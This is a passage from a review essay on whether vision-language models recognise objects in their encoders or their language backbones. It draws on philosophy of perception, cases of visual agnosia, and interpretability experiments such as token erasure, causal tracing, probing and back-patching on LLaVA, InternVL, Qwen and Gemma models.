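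The first premise is that infants perceive colours in categories. Four-month-olds move their eyes to a coloured patch faster when it and its background belong to different colour categories, such as blue on green, than when both are shades of one category, even though the measured difference in colour is the same. The second premise is that younger infants do not use colour categories in thought. At seven and a half months, infants looked longer when an object passed behind a narrow screen and came out with a new shape, but not when only its colour had changed. At eleven and a half months, they reacted to the colour change too. Block concludes that the younger infants have perceptual categories for colours but no concepts of them.

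The reply disputes both premises. Infants' vision could be sensitive to categories without representing them if it shifts colours toward a few typical shades. Suppose the most typical green lies at 0 on a scale and the most typical blue at 10, and vision moves every shade a quarter of the way toward the nearer one. Evenly spaced shades at 2, 4 and 6 then end up at 1.5, 3 and 7. The two greens now differ by 1.5, while the blue differs from the nearer green by 4. The blue patch therefore stands out more, although nothing in the system represents the category blue.

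The reply cites evidence against the second premise, including a 2009 experiment by Kaldy and Blaser, who chose colour and shape changes that drew infants' attention equally. Nine-month-olds looked longer at both changes. Infants of seven and a half months also reacted to a colour change after watching red containers used for one job and green containers for another. Block answers that this training may have led them to notice colour for the first time. Kaldy and Blaser's experiment had no such training, so it is harder for him to explain. The reply concludes that infants probably use colour concepts but notice, or are surprised by, only some colour changes. It grants that the evidence is not decisive, and colour categories may work differently from kinds of object.

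The distinction between sensitivity and representation is useful for VLMs. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* calls a representation of a category explicit if it, or a separable part of it, stands for that category and nothing more specific. The word "green" in a sentence meets this condition, but the green area of a photograph doesn't because it also shows the exact shade. An encoder's vectors could resemble the photograph, with the kind of bird mixed in with details of pose and plumage, or they could contain a direction along which every heron has the same value. A probe might identify herons in both cases, so its accuracy would not show which form of representation the network uses.

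In *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, Gauker (2017) gives an account of perception that needs no explicit categories. He treats perceptions as points in a space of similarities, with no concepts inside them. His theory is about people, so the apparent resemblance between these points and an encoder's vectors is not evidence about what training puts into those vectors.

Philosophers also disagree about whether having a concept requires an ability to reason. Quilty-Dunn argues that having a concept means storing a certain mental symbol, which a creature could use to identify things by sight even if it lacked the memory to draw any inference with it. Elisabeth Camp, whom he criticizes, holds that a thinker must be able to combine a concept freely with others when the object is absent. A heron direction in a vision encoder could perhaps count as a concept for Quilty-Dunn but not for Camp,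 because the encoder produces it only in response to an image and cannot combine it with anything.

### When recognition fails but sight or knowledge survives

Brain damage can impair some of these abilities and spare others. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* defines visual agnosia as a failure to recognise things by sight despite adequate eyesight, language and general mental ability. Heinrich Lissauer distinguished two forms in the nineteenth century. People with apperceptive agnosia often see colour and texture but cannot make out shapes. They have trouble copying a drawing of an object, even if they can draw that object from memory. People with associative agnosia may copy a drawing well without knowing what it shows. Some of them cannot recognise a dog by sight but can recognise one by touch, so they have not lost the concept.

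People with optic aphasia have trouble naming what they see, although they can show that they know what it is. *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* describes a patient, AA, who sorted 32 out of 32 pictures correctly into animals, vegetables and tools when the examiner supplied those category names. She scored 17 out of 30 at naming colours, but made no errors in five trials of pointing to a colour the examiner named. Animals, vegetables and tools are much broader categories than "heron", so her perfect sorting score does not show that she could group finer kinds.

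The symptoms of associative agnosia are compatible with both sides of the dispute over whether vision represents kinds. Some philosophers take them as evidence that it does. Patients can still group lines into shapes, they argue, so they must have lost a higher level of perception. But damage to the link between vision and knowledge would have similar effects. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* describes the associative form this way, as intact high-level perception that fails to activate the meaning of the object.

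The two forms are also a simplification. *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG* notes growing recognition that damage to any one of many visual processing steps can cause agnosia. In *Associative Visual Agnosia*, Charnallet, Carbonnel and colleagues (2008) describe a patient with severe agnosia. Standard theories would have to attribute this to damage at two levels, one that stores the shapes of objects and one that stores their visual meaning. Charnallet and colleagues prefer an explanation based on memories of particular episodes, with no separate store of general descriptions.

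Perception and knowledge may also depend on each other over time. H.J.A., a man with profound agnosia, gradually got worse at drawing objects from memory. *Making Memories* suggests that visual memory may decline when poor perception no longer keeps it up to date. Damage to a VLM's encoder would not cause this gradual decline if the model's weights then stayed fixed, but it might if training continued.

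### What does the recognizing

Engineers often say that the encoder recognizes the object and the backbone reasons about it. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to similar statements about brains, arguing that words such as "sees", "thinks" and "knows" make sense only for a whole person or animal. People judge whether someone sees a heron by what she does, such as pointing at it or following it with her eyes. A brain does none of these things, so in their view it is nonsense, and so neither true nor false, to say that a brain sees. They call this error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

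The argument does not cover every psychological word, since Hacker accepts that a leg can hurt. It is also a problem for anyone who credits recognition to the whole VLM instead of the encoder. The argument rests on a remark by Wittgenstein, quoted in *Do Brains Think?*, that limits such words to human beings and things that behave like them. A program that produces text about pictures may not behave enough like a person to qualify.

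Daniel Dennett replied that researchers can explain a complex ability by assigning simpler versions of it to a system's parts, and still simpler ones to the parts of those parts. The explanation works if the simplest parts need no psychological description. *The Nonsense View* argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails even by their own standards. For a VLM, Dennett's approach seems more useful. A researcher can replace "the encoder recognizes herons" with "the encoder's vectors separate herons from storks" and test the second claim with a probe. Bennett and Hacker's warning still matters if someone then concludes that the encoder can name or reason about herons.

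Another mistake is to count everything that influences recognition as part of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa criticize the philosopher Andy Clark's view that thinking can extend into tools outside the head. They joke that on this view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The pencil affects the calculation, but they deny that this makes it part of the thinking, and they call that inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. Similarly, a smeared camera lens may cause a VLM to misname a heron, but that does not make the lens part of the recognition.

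An encoder does much more than a lens, but it is unclear whether it carries out part of the recognition or only prepares the input. Adams and Aizawa propose that cognitive processes involve non-derived content, which is meaning that does not depend on people's conventions. The written word "heron" has derived content. An encoder's vectors are hard to classify by this test because no one assigned them meanings, yet training shaped them to match captions that people wrote.

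Defenders of extended cognition can reply that a single neuron doesn't think either, but is part of a thinking system because of what it contributes. By that standard, a component of a VLM is part of recognition if it does some of the sorting by kind. The lens still doesn't count, because it transmits herons and buses in the same way. The encoder counts if its representations of different herons are more similar than the herons' pixels are, and the backbone counts if it continues the sorting.

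### What each account predicts inside a VLM

All these theories are about people, but each suggests something to look for in a VLM. If vision outputs concepts, as Mandelbaum holds, the output of the visual part should explicitly represent the kind of object, in the same form the backbone uses for the written word. Patching that representation from a run on a photograph of a heron into a run on a photograph of a bus should then change both the name the model gives and its answer about what the object eats. On Fodor's version, "bird" should be easier to find in that output than "heron".

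If Block's account extends to kinds of object, it also predicts explicit categories in the visual part, but in a different form from those used for reasoning, so some later step would have to convert them. Removing the visual category for herons should stop the model from recognising photographs of herons but not change its answer to "Do herons eat fish?"

If perception delivers only appearances, the visual vectors should group things by how they look. A plastic heron decoy should be grouped with real herons, while a downy heron chick might not be. Any representation that groups the chick with its parents and excludes the decoy should appear later in the model, where it can use what it has learned from text.

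If the whole system does the recognising, experiments that trace an image through the model's layers should find that the object's kind becomes identifiable gradually, with no point at which visual processing is complete. Components that help the model name a heron in a picture should also help it recall what herons eat, even when the question includes no picture.

Agnosia suggests a way to compare these possibilities by damaging the model at different depths. If the model has stages like those Lissauer described, damage to early layers should leave it unable to describe the bird's outline. Damage to middle layers should leave it able to describe a long neck and grey wings but unable to group the bird with other herons. After damage to layers near the output, it should still group two herons together and fail only to name them.

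## Where in the network an object is recognised

Researchers can damage a model at a chosen depth, for example by erasing the visual tokens that cover an object just before they enter the language backbone. Most of these experiments have used open adapter models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, especially LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023. Larger and newer systems may work differently.

### Erasing the object's tokens

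Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, erased object tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose CLIP encoder turns an image into 576 visual tokens. They used COCO photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and chose targets that covered about 2 to 4 per cent of the picture. Because a model can guess that a kitchen contains an oven without using the pixels that show it, they kept a photograph only if LLaVA identified the object normally and failed when noise covered it. They replaced each erased token with the average visual token from 50,000 other images, which is closer to what the backbone normally receives than a vector of zeros.

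When Neo and colleagues erased the tokens at an object's position, 13 on average, LLaVA left the object out of a third of the descriptions that had included it. When they also erased the ring of tokens around the object, 33 tokens in all, the share rose to 72 per cent. When they erased 40 random tokens instead, it was only 2 per cent. Information about what an object is therefore enters the backbone mostly at the object's own position and just beside it. The neighbouring tokens probably matter because the encoder's attention layers have already mixed information between adjacent patches.

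They also applied the logit lens to the visual tokens in 170 photographs of larger objects. In the best layer for each photograph, the right word scored highest at 23.7 per cent of the object's positions. The best layer was, on average, layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model, the right word scored highest at 6.5 per cent of positions, and the best layer was, on average, layer 25.1 of 29.

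The logit lens detects the object's kind only when it is in the form that the output layer uses. The same information may have been present much earlier in a form that does not resemble a word, so detecting it at layer 26 does not establish that LLaVA recognises the object there.

LLaVA also begins to use the object's tokens before then. Neo and colleagues asked it 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and used attention knockout to stop the last position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Blocking this attention in layers 1 to 10 had almost no effect. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 made 18 per cent of the correct answers wrong, and blocking it in every layer made 33 per cent wrong. Erasing the same tokens had made 87 per cent wrong, so much of the information must reach the last position indirectly, perhaps through the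 words of the question.

### From the picture to the last position

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, looked for such routes with activation patching, which they call causal tracing. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, an early VLM from Alibaba, 500 COCO photographs with questions such as "Is there a bus in the image?" Each trial had three runs. The first used the original photograph and the second added random noise to all of it. The third used the noisy photograph but restored one component's output, at one layer, from the first run. From the probability P of "Yes" in each run, they calculated a recovery rate:

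RR = (P_patched − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

If noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and restoring the output raises it to 0.6, the recovery rate is 0.5. Li and colleagues calculated this rate for the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the vectors passed between layers, in all 32 layers and at seven groups of positions.

The important feed-forward steps were at the object's visual tokens in early layers, at the word for the object in the question in middle layers, and at the last position in late layers. The last position's attention outputs mattered most in the middle layers, and its attention to the object's visual tokens and to the word for the object rose sharply around layer 15. The word in the question therefore seems to be one of the indirect routes.

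However, the middle stage may depend on how Li and colleagues worded the question. "Is there a bus in the image?" names the object, so the model only has to check whether the picture matches the name. "What is this?" doesn't name the object, so there is no object word where visual information could collect. Noise also hides colour, outline and background together, so a restored output may help the model answer without representing what kind of object is shown.

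Li and colleagues found that adding the most influential middle-layer outputs back in at later layers made five VLMs less likely to report objects that were not in the picture.

### Heads for naming and heads for locating

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, altered only the object, using an image-editing model to remove it and fill in the background. They then took the output of one attention head at a time from the run on the original photograph and patched it into the run on the edited one. They tested classification (saying whether the object was present) and localisation (giving the coordinates of a box around it) in LLaVA-1.5, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and InternVL-3.5-8B, a more recent adapter model.

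Nearly all the attention heads had no effect on either task. Most of the heads that had an effect were in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. The two tasks shared two of their ten most influential heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the tasks depend on largely different heads.

Classification and localisation share more heads than that suggests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 20 of the 50 most influential heads were the same for both tasks. The model's backbone has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share only two or three. Some of the remaining difference may come from the answer format, since classification required a yes or no and localisation required numbers.

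Setting the classification heads to zero also made localisation much worse, while removing the same number of low-ranked heads did little harm. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the models first identify an object and then locate it. That is plausible, but they measured only localisation in this experiment. We don't know whether LLaVA could still name objects after losing its localisation heads, so the result is not a double dissociation. Both tasks are also perceptual, so even a clean separation between them would not show that perception is separate from reasoning.

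Their experiments on the visual tokens are more informative about the encoder. They erased the object's tokens in one test and shuffled all the visual tokens in another, then asked the models to list the objects in the picture or locate one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | Normal | Object's tokens erased | All tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | 58 | 19 | 62 |
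| LLaVA-1.5-7B, locating | 35 | 6 | 2 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, naming | 83 | 33 | 81 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, locating | 73 | 11 | 5 |

Shuffling the tokens ruined localisation but barely affected naming. If the backbone recognised a bird by combining a beak in one place with legs in another, shuffling should have made naming harder. The encoder's vectors must already contain enough information to name the object without the tokens' original order. This is strong evidence that recognition of common kinds happens mostly in the encoder. The result may not extend to finer kinds, because COCO labels a heron only as "bird". Telling a heron from a stork could depend more on how the parts fit together.

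### Important positions outside the object

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, found that information about an object does not stay within its outline inside the encoder, although the erasure results might suggest that it does so throughout the network. They corrupted an image and restored one encoder activation at a time, much as Li and colleagues did in the backbone. In CLIP, they measured how much of the image's similarity to a phrase, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", each restored activation recovered. Over 100 samples, the correlation between this effect and the overlap of the activation's patch with a box around the object described was only 0.062. In six other VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

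Their measure of overlap makes some tokens look more misplaced than they are. It divides the area the patch and the box share by the total area they cover. A patch wholly inside a box the size of 20 patches therefore scores 1/20, or 0.05. The main example of an influential token with little overlap scored 0.049, so it could lie in the middle of the target. But several other influential tokens had no overlap at all, which the size of the box cannot explain.

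Both sets of findings can be right. The encoder's layers exchange information across the whole image, so a background position can affect the result during processing, and the final vectors can still hold most of the information about an object at the object's own position. The CLIP experiment also measured effects on the single summary vector, which LLaVA's backbone does not receive.

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) also linked words to particular image regions, using a different method. For each layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, they trained a transcoder, a simplified stand-in for the layer's feed-forward step. Each transcoder reproduces the step's output using only 64 of 40,960 features at a time, which lets researchers trace a path from an image patch to a word. In captions,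 the words for objects depended on a small number of patches in matching regions.

As a control, they paired photographs with questions that did not need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the patches that the method ranked highest changed almost nothing, so the method does not find a visual path behind every answer. But the evidence for the matching regions is mainly worked examples, so it is unclear how reliable the match is.

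### Visual processing inside the backbone

The backbone processes the visual tokens further. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained probes to tell which row and column of the image each token came from. The probes succeeded in the encoders' early layers but mostly failed by the last ones. In the backbones, their accuracy started low and then rose, peaking at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 in InternVL. The backbone seems to rebuild the layout from the order of the tokens and from traces of position left at the image's four corners. Locating an object is a perceptual task by almost any definition, and the encoders in these models do not finish it.

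In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) examined value vectors to find out whether the backbone also improves other visual information. In an attention layer, each position produces a key, which helps determine how much other positions draw on it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The values at the visual tokens, like everything else there, can't depend on the question.

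They tested these vectors on six tasks, mostly by comparing vectors directly, without training a classifier. The results below are for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 that uses a SigLIP encoder. Higher scores are better, but the tasks use different scales.

| Task | The VLM's encoder, after the projector | Best values in the backbone | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
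| Marking a similar object across pictures | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Marking a named kind of object | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Marking an object that a phrase describes | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching points on two objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The backbone's best values beat its input on every task, but that comparison somewhat favours the backbone, because Liu and colleagues picked the best result from all its layers and heads. The trend across layers is better evidence. On the tasks that involve marking objects, performance improved gradually and then fell steeply. Liu and colleagues say the rise lasts for the first two-thirds of the layers, but they also put the peak at layers 14 and 15, about halfway through this 28-layer backbone. Performance on the matching tasks improved mainly in layers 7 to 10 and then declined. They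 suggest that the later layers lose visual detail as they shift to producing text. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT.

The third row is the closest to recognising kinds. In that row, the original SigLIP, before any training as part of a VLM, did better than anything Liu and colleagues found inside the finished model. It also outscored the VLM's version of the encoder on all six tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the VLM encoder's lower scores to further training, but they measured it after the projector, which could itself have lost some of the information.

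### When the backbone makes up for a weaker encoder

In Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, the researchers tested whether the backbone can take over some of the encoder's work. They used parts of animals and people, such as a bird's beak or a cat's ear, because a few patches of ear are hard to identify without the rest of the cat. The data covered 2,840 such parts in 567 images. They applied the logit lens at the part's positions and scored how highly the right word ranked:

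score = 1 − log(rank) / log(V)

Here V is the number of entries in the vocabulary. With 32,000 entries, as in LLaVA-1.5, a word ranked first scores 1 and a word ranked tenth scores 0.78. Each part's score was the highest score at any of its positions. This score averaged about 0.8 or more in all three main models: LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion, and BakLLaVA, a related model with 7 billion.

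Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the backbone lowered the scores slightly. Blocking it in both the encoder and the backbone lowered them a great deal, although the models could still identify a few parts, such as a person's leg. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the scores in LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered most of the way to normal. These results suggest that the encoder normally does nearly all of the processing that relates a part to its surroundings, but in LLaVA-1.5-13B the backbone did it when the encoder could not.

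The recovery depended on the size of the model and on which encoder layers Takishita and colleagues blocked. With the last six of the encoder's 24 layers blocked, the 13-billion-weight model scored almost the same as when intact, while the smaller models did not fully recover. As they blocked more of the encoder, the scores in the larger model also rose at later layers of the backbone, as we would expect if those layers were making up for the blocked ones.

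They conclude that the backbone cannot replace some low-level visual processing in the encoder's first six layers, but their results point to the middle layers. Most of the permanent loss came when they blocked attention in layers 7 to 18. Leaving attention intact in only the first six layers gave almost the same score as blocking it in all 24, so attention in those six layers made little difference by itself.

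A researcher who blocked only the last six encoder layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B might therefore have wrongly concluded that those layers do nothing for recognition. The scores measure whether the right word can be read from the visual tokens, but the model might not use that word in its answer. Blocking attention is also a milder test than replacing the encoder or whole layers of the backbone, because the rest of the encoder keeps running.

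### Information that does not reach the answer

VLMs can also fail to use information that their encoders provide. The earlier comparison with CLIP found this for naming kinds of object, and *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) found it for simple drawings. Its seven tasks included judging whether two circles overlap and counting how often two lines cross. Four leading commercial models averaged 58 per cent accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78 per cent.

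To find the cause, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoders of two small open models. On the circles and the crossing lines, the probes reached at least 99.47 per cent accuracy, using features from both before and after the projector. The researchers conclude that the encoders capture enough information and the language models fail to turn it into correct answers. This is good evidence for the two small models on those two tasks, but it doesn't show why the commercial models failed, since nobody probed their encoders. The probes were also trained on examples of the same drawings, while the VLMs answered without such training.

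There is little evidence of how well the largest current models do on the same test. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a page that collects benchmark results, listed scores for small models in April 2026, including 61.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.4 for InternVL3.5-8B and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Such pages can mix results from different set-ups.

Larger models have also struggled with BabyVision, a newer test of basic visual skills. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro led by a wide margin and scored 83.3 per cent at tracing lines through crossings, a task on which most of the other models scored zero. Their makers have since released newer models. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, July 2026) still reported failures on tasks that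 people find almost trivial, although not all of those tasks are visual. None of these scores shows whether a failure began in the encoder or the backbone.

Liu and colleagues compared a model's answers with its own value vectors. In their clearest case, 234 questions asked which of two pictures shared the art style of a third. They averaged the values for each picture and chose the one whose average was more similar to the third's. This method was right 81 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 54 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In 33.3 per cent of the questions, the values gave the right choice and the model gave the wrong one. A model that guessed without using the values would produce about 37 per cent such cases (0.81 × 0.46), so the model tested seems to have made very little use of them. The gap was smaller for other tasks,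 at 18.5 per cent for overall visual similarity and 7.5 per cent for matching points.

Liu and colleagues note that *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), by Stephanie Fu and colleagues, also found that VLMs can do worse than their visual encoders and underuse what the encoders provide. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites further research suggesting that some perceptual failures start in the backbone.

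A correct answer does not prove that a model used the visual information either. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens from open VLMs barely lowered their scores on a popular hallucination benchmark. The models might have been guessing from the question, or the remaining tokens might have contained the same information. The second explanation is more likely in the experiments by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who excluded photographs in which the models could guess the object from its surroundings. Erasing a random 48 per cent of the tokens lowered InternVL's naming accuracy from 83 to 82 per cent, while erasing the object's own tokens lowered it to 33. On other tests, Lan and Walter found that VLMs do use the image, but that losing fine visual detail affects their answers less than their accuracy would suggest.

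### Whether the encoder is the perceiver

If we treat the encoder as the perceiver, we have to say that a VLM sees two lines cross and then misreports it. A successful probe only weakly supports this view. The patient AA misnamed colours but showed that she recognised them by pointing, whereas a probe's answers are not the model's own. Stronger evidence would come from another task in which the VLM itself uses the same information, such as choosing which of two drawings has the same number of crossings as a third. If it succeeded there and failed only when asked for the number, the fault would lie in naming or counting. If it failed at both, the information would be available in the encoder, but the VLM would not perceive it.

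The compensation experiment raises a different problem for equating the perceptual part with the encoder. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the encoder normally relates an ear to the rest of the cat, but the backbone can do this when the encoder's last layers are blocked. Someone who defines the perceptual part by its function therefore can't simply identify it with the encoder's weights.

No single layer marks the end of visual processing in LLaVA-OneVision or LLaVA-1.5-7B, because different kinds of visual information peak at different depths. In LLaVA-OneVision, the matching tasks peak several layers before the tasks that involve marking objects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, information about position peaks at layer 12, among the layers whose heads already use the object's tokens to produce an answer. This is a problem for a two-part view that places the boundary inside the backbone, where the visual tokens stop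 improving. But perception and the steps that follow it could still use separate components within the same layers.

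## Whether images and text come to be represented in the same form

A language backbone can learn from text that herons eat fish. To apply this to a photograph of a heron, it needs a vector for the bird that it can use as it uses the word "heron". If a VLM uses one reasoner for both images and text, its perceptual part must therefore produce output that the reasoner can treat like text. If images and text keep different forms throughout the network, the model has to convert one into the other or reason about them separately.

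Researchers often measure whether an image's vectors lie close to those of its caption, or whether two networks arrange the same items in the same pattern. A shared reasoner requires that the same later components can use both inputs, which is not quite what either method measures.

### The same task in pictures and in words

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, looked for those components directly. They built five tasks that a model can do from an image or from an equivalent text:

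- counting the objects of one kind, such as the trees in a picture or in a list of words;
- calculating with two numbers;
- naming the colour of an object from its place in a row;
- recalling a fact about a famous person or landmark;
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

Of the five tasks, counting depends most directly on recognising kinds of object, since the objects came from 30 everyday types such as bananas and forks. The researchers tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. All three have an adapter design, but Gemma 3's backbone also learned from images during pretraining. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, the model was more accurate with text than with images.

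Nikankin and colleagues then searched for a circuit for each version of each task. They treated every attention head, and every single neuron in a feed-forward step, as a separate component at each position in the sequence. Patching them one at a time would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if a component's activation came from a prompt with a different answer. They ranked the components by this estimate and kept the smallest top share with a faithfulness above 80 per cent:

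F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

Here D is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the other prompt's answer. D_full is the value of D for the intact model, D_circuit is its value when only the circuit keeps its normal activations, and D_none is its value when no component does. If D_full is 5, D_circuit is 3.5 and D_none is −3, the faithfulness is 6.5/8, or 0.81, and the circuit just qualifies.

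The researchers compared the circuits for pictures and text at three groups of positions. The data positions hold the image or the text that replaces it, the query positions hold the question, and the answer position is the last one. For each group, they divided the number of components the two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either, then rescaled the result so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0 per cent and identical circuits score 100 per cent. The average score was close to zero at the data positions, 12 per cent at the query positions and 38 per cent at the answer position.

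These percentages make the circuits look more separate than they are. If two 100-component circuits share 55 components, the ratio is 55/145, or 0.38, even though more than half of each circuit is shared. Likewise, 12 per cent corresponds to about 21 shared components in 100. The visual circuits were usually larger, and a difference in size lowers the ratio further. An imperfect search would lower it too, since even two searches for the same text task might find different circuits if they used different prompts.

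The lack of overlap at the data positions is unsurprising because the model processes patches in one case and words in the other. The low overlap at the query positions is more puzzling, since the words there are almost the same in both versions.

### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Different components can do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether parts of the two circuits were interchangeable. For text questions, they kept the text circuit's components at the data and answer positions but replaced those at the query positions with the visual circuit's. They also did the reverse, and compared the results with those from swapping in an equal number of random components.

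| Positions | Average overlap | Faithfulness after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | No better than with random components |
| Query | 12% | Close to that of the original circuit |
| Answer | 38% | Close to that of the original circuit |

The most informative exchange for our question applied the text circuit's query components to images. These components could use what the visual data components had extracted, so the representations of images and text must have been partly compatible by that point. The failure at the data positions is harder to interpret. Combining image patches and processing words are different tasks, so exchanging the components that do them should fail even if both produce the same kind of output.

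Processing labelled "query" or "answer" is also not necessarily reasoning. To count the bananas in a picture, components at the query positions may have to identify which visual tokens show bananas, and that could be part of recognising them.

### Sending late vectors back to early layers

Nikankin and colleagues measured how similar each visual token was to the closest token in the equivalent text, layer by layer. The similarity rose gradually and became high only after later positions had taken up information from the image. In Gemma 3, however, it was high through most of the network.

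The researchers reasoned that the models might answer visual questions more easily if the text-like vectors were available at earlier layers. To test this, they used a method they call back-patching. They ran the model once, recorded the visual tokens' vectors at a late layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This raised accuracy on the visual tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32 per cent of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new questions.

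Back-patching also gives the model more computation, because some layers process the visual tokens twice. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied it to the text versions, where it helped less in roughly 79 per cent of the comparisons. Extra computation alone therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the control can't show that the text-like form caused it. Tests of LLaVA-OneVision's value vectors found that later layers also refine visual information, so the second run may have started with a better description of the picture.

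Back-patching did little for factual recall. Pixtral-12B scored 83.4 per cent when given the name of the person or landmark and 45.0 per cent when given a picture, and back-patching recovered 2.4 points of that 38.4-point gap. The gains in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 were 0.3 and 1.8 points, and for both models the text control did better in more than half of the comparisons. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that these models may need more processing at the query positions to identify who or what is in the picture.

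### Recognising first and recalling second

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, offer a more specific explanation for poor factual recall. When a text-only model reads "Perito Moreno Glacier", feed-forward steps in its early layers retrieve facts about the glacier at the positions of the name. Later layers pass the relevant fact to the last position. A VLM that receives a photograph must first identify the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. If it identifies the glacier only in the middle layers, it can't return to the early layers that retrieve the facts before it produces its next token.

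To measure the loss, Venhoff and colleagues created 15,000 questions about images from Wikipedia. They first asked each VLM to identify the main subject of an image and discarded the question if it failed. Otherwise, they compared the VLM's answer to the question with the answer its text backbone gave when the subject was named in writing. They continued until they had 1,000 valid questions for each VLM and its backbone. Of 14 VLMs, 11 did worse than their backbones, the two Gemma 3 models showed no difference, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first.

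| Model | Name in text | Picture | Name in text, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

The filter matters because a model that can't recognise a landmark can't recall facts about it. Nikankin and colleagues, who didn't use such a filter, found a gap of 14 points between text and pictures in Gemma 3 12B, while Venhoff and colleagues, who did, found none. The tasks differed in other ways, but much of the gap in Gemma 3 may come from the model failing to recognise the subject.

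The LLaVA models may also have scored low because they lost some facts when visual training changed the backbone's weights. Asking the finished VLM the same questions with the name in writing would distinguish lost facts from facts it can't retrieve from a picture.

Evidence from inside the models fits the two-hop account better than it fits simple forgetting. Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much each layer's attention and feed-forward steps contributed to 100 correct answers. The text backbones relied on early layers at the name and on middle-to-late layers at the last position. With pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE, a newer model of the same type, relied only on the middle-to-late layers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on both sets of layers with pictures too.

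They also trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed, using the vectors at the question's positions. In the three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply only in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they did well at every layer. GPT-4.1 wrote each question for the kind of object shown, so the wording may have helped the probes. But the LLaVA models received similar questions, and probes on their early layers still did poorly.

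These probes measure when the object's kind reaches the question, but the model may recognise the object earlier. The shuffling experiment showed that LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens, before they enter the backbone, already contain enough information to name common objects. For these objects, the delay may come from converting that information into a form the backbone can use, or from moving it to the question. Probes on the visual tokens would help separate the two.

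### Two ways to repair the recall

Venhoff and colleagues tried to restore the missing step by copying the outputs of early feed-forward steps from the text backbone into the VLM. For each LLaVA model, they used 100 questions that the backbone had answered correctly and the VLM had not. A picture has no tokens for a name, so they used gradients to choose where in the VLM's sequence to insert the outputs. This corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16 per cent, and back-patching corrected 13 per cent.

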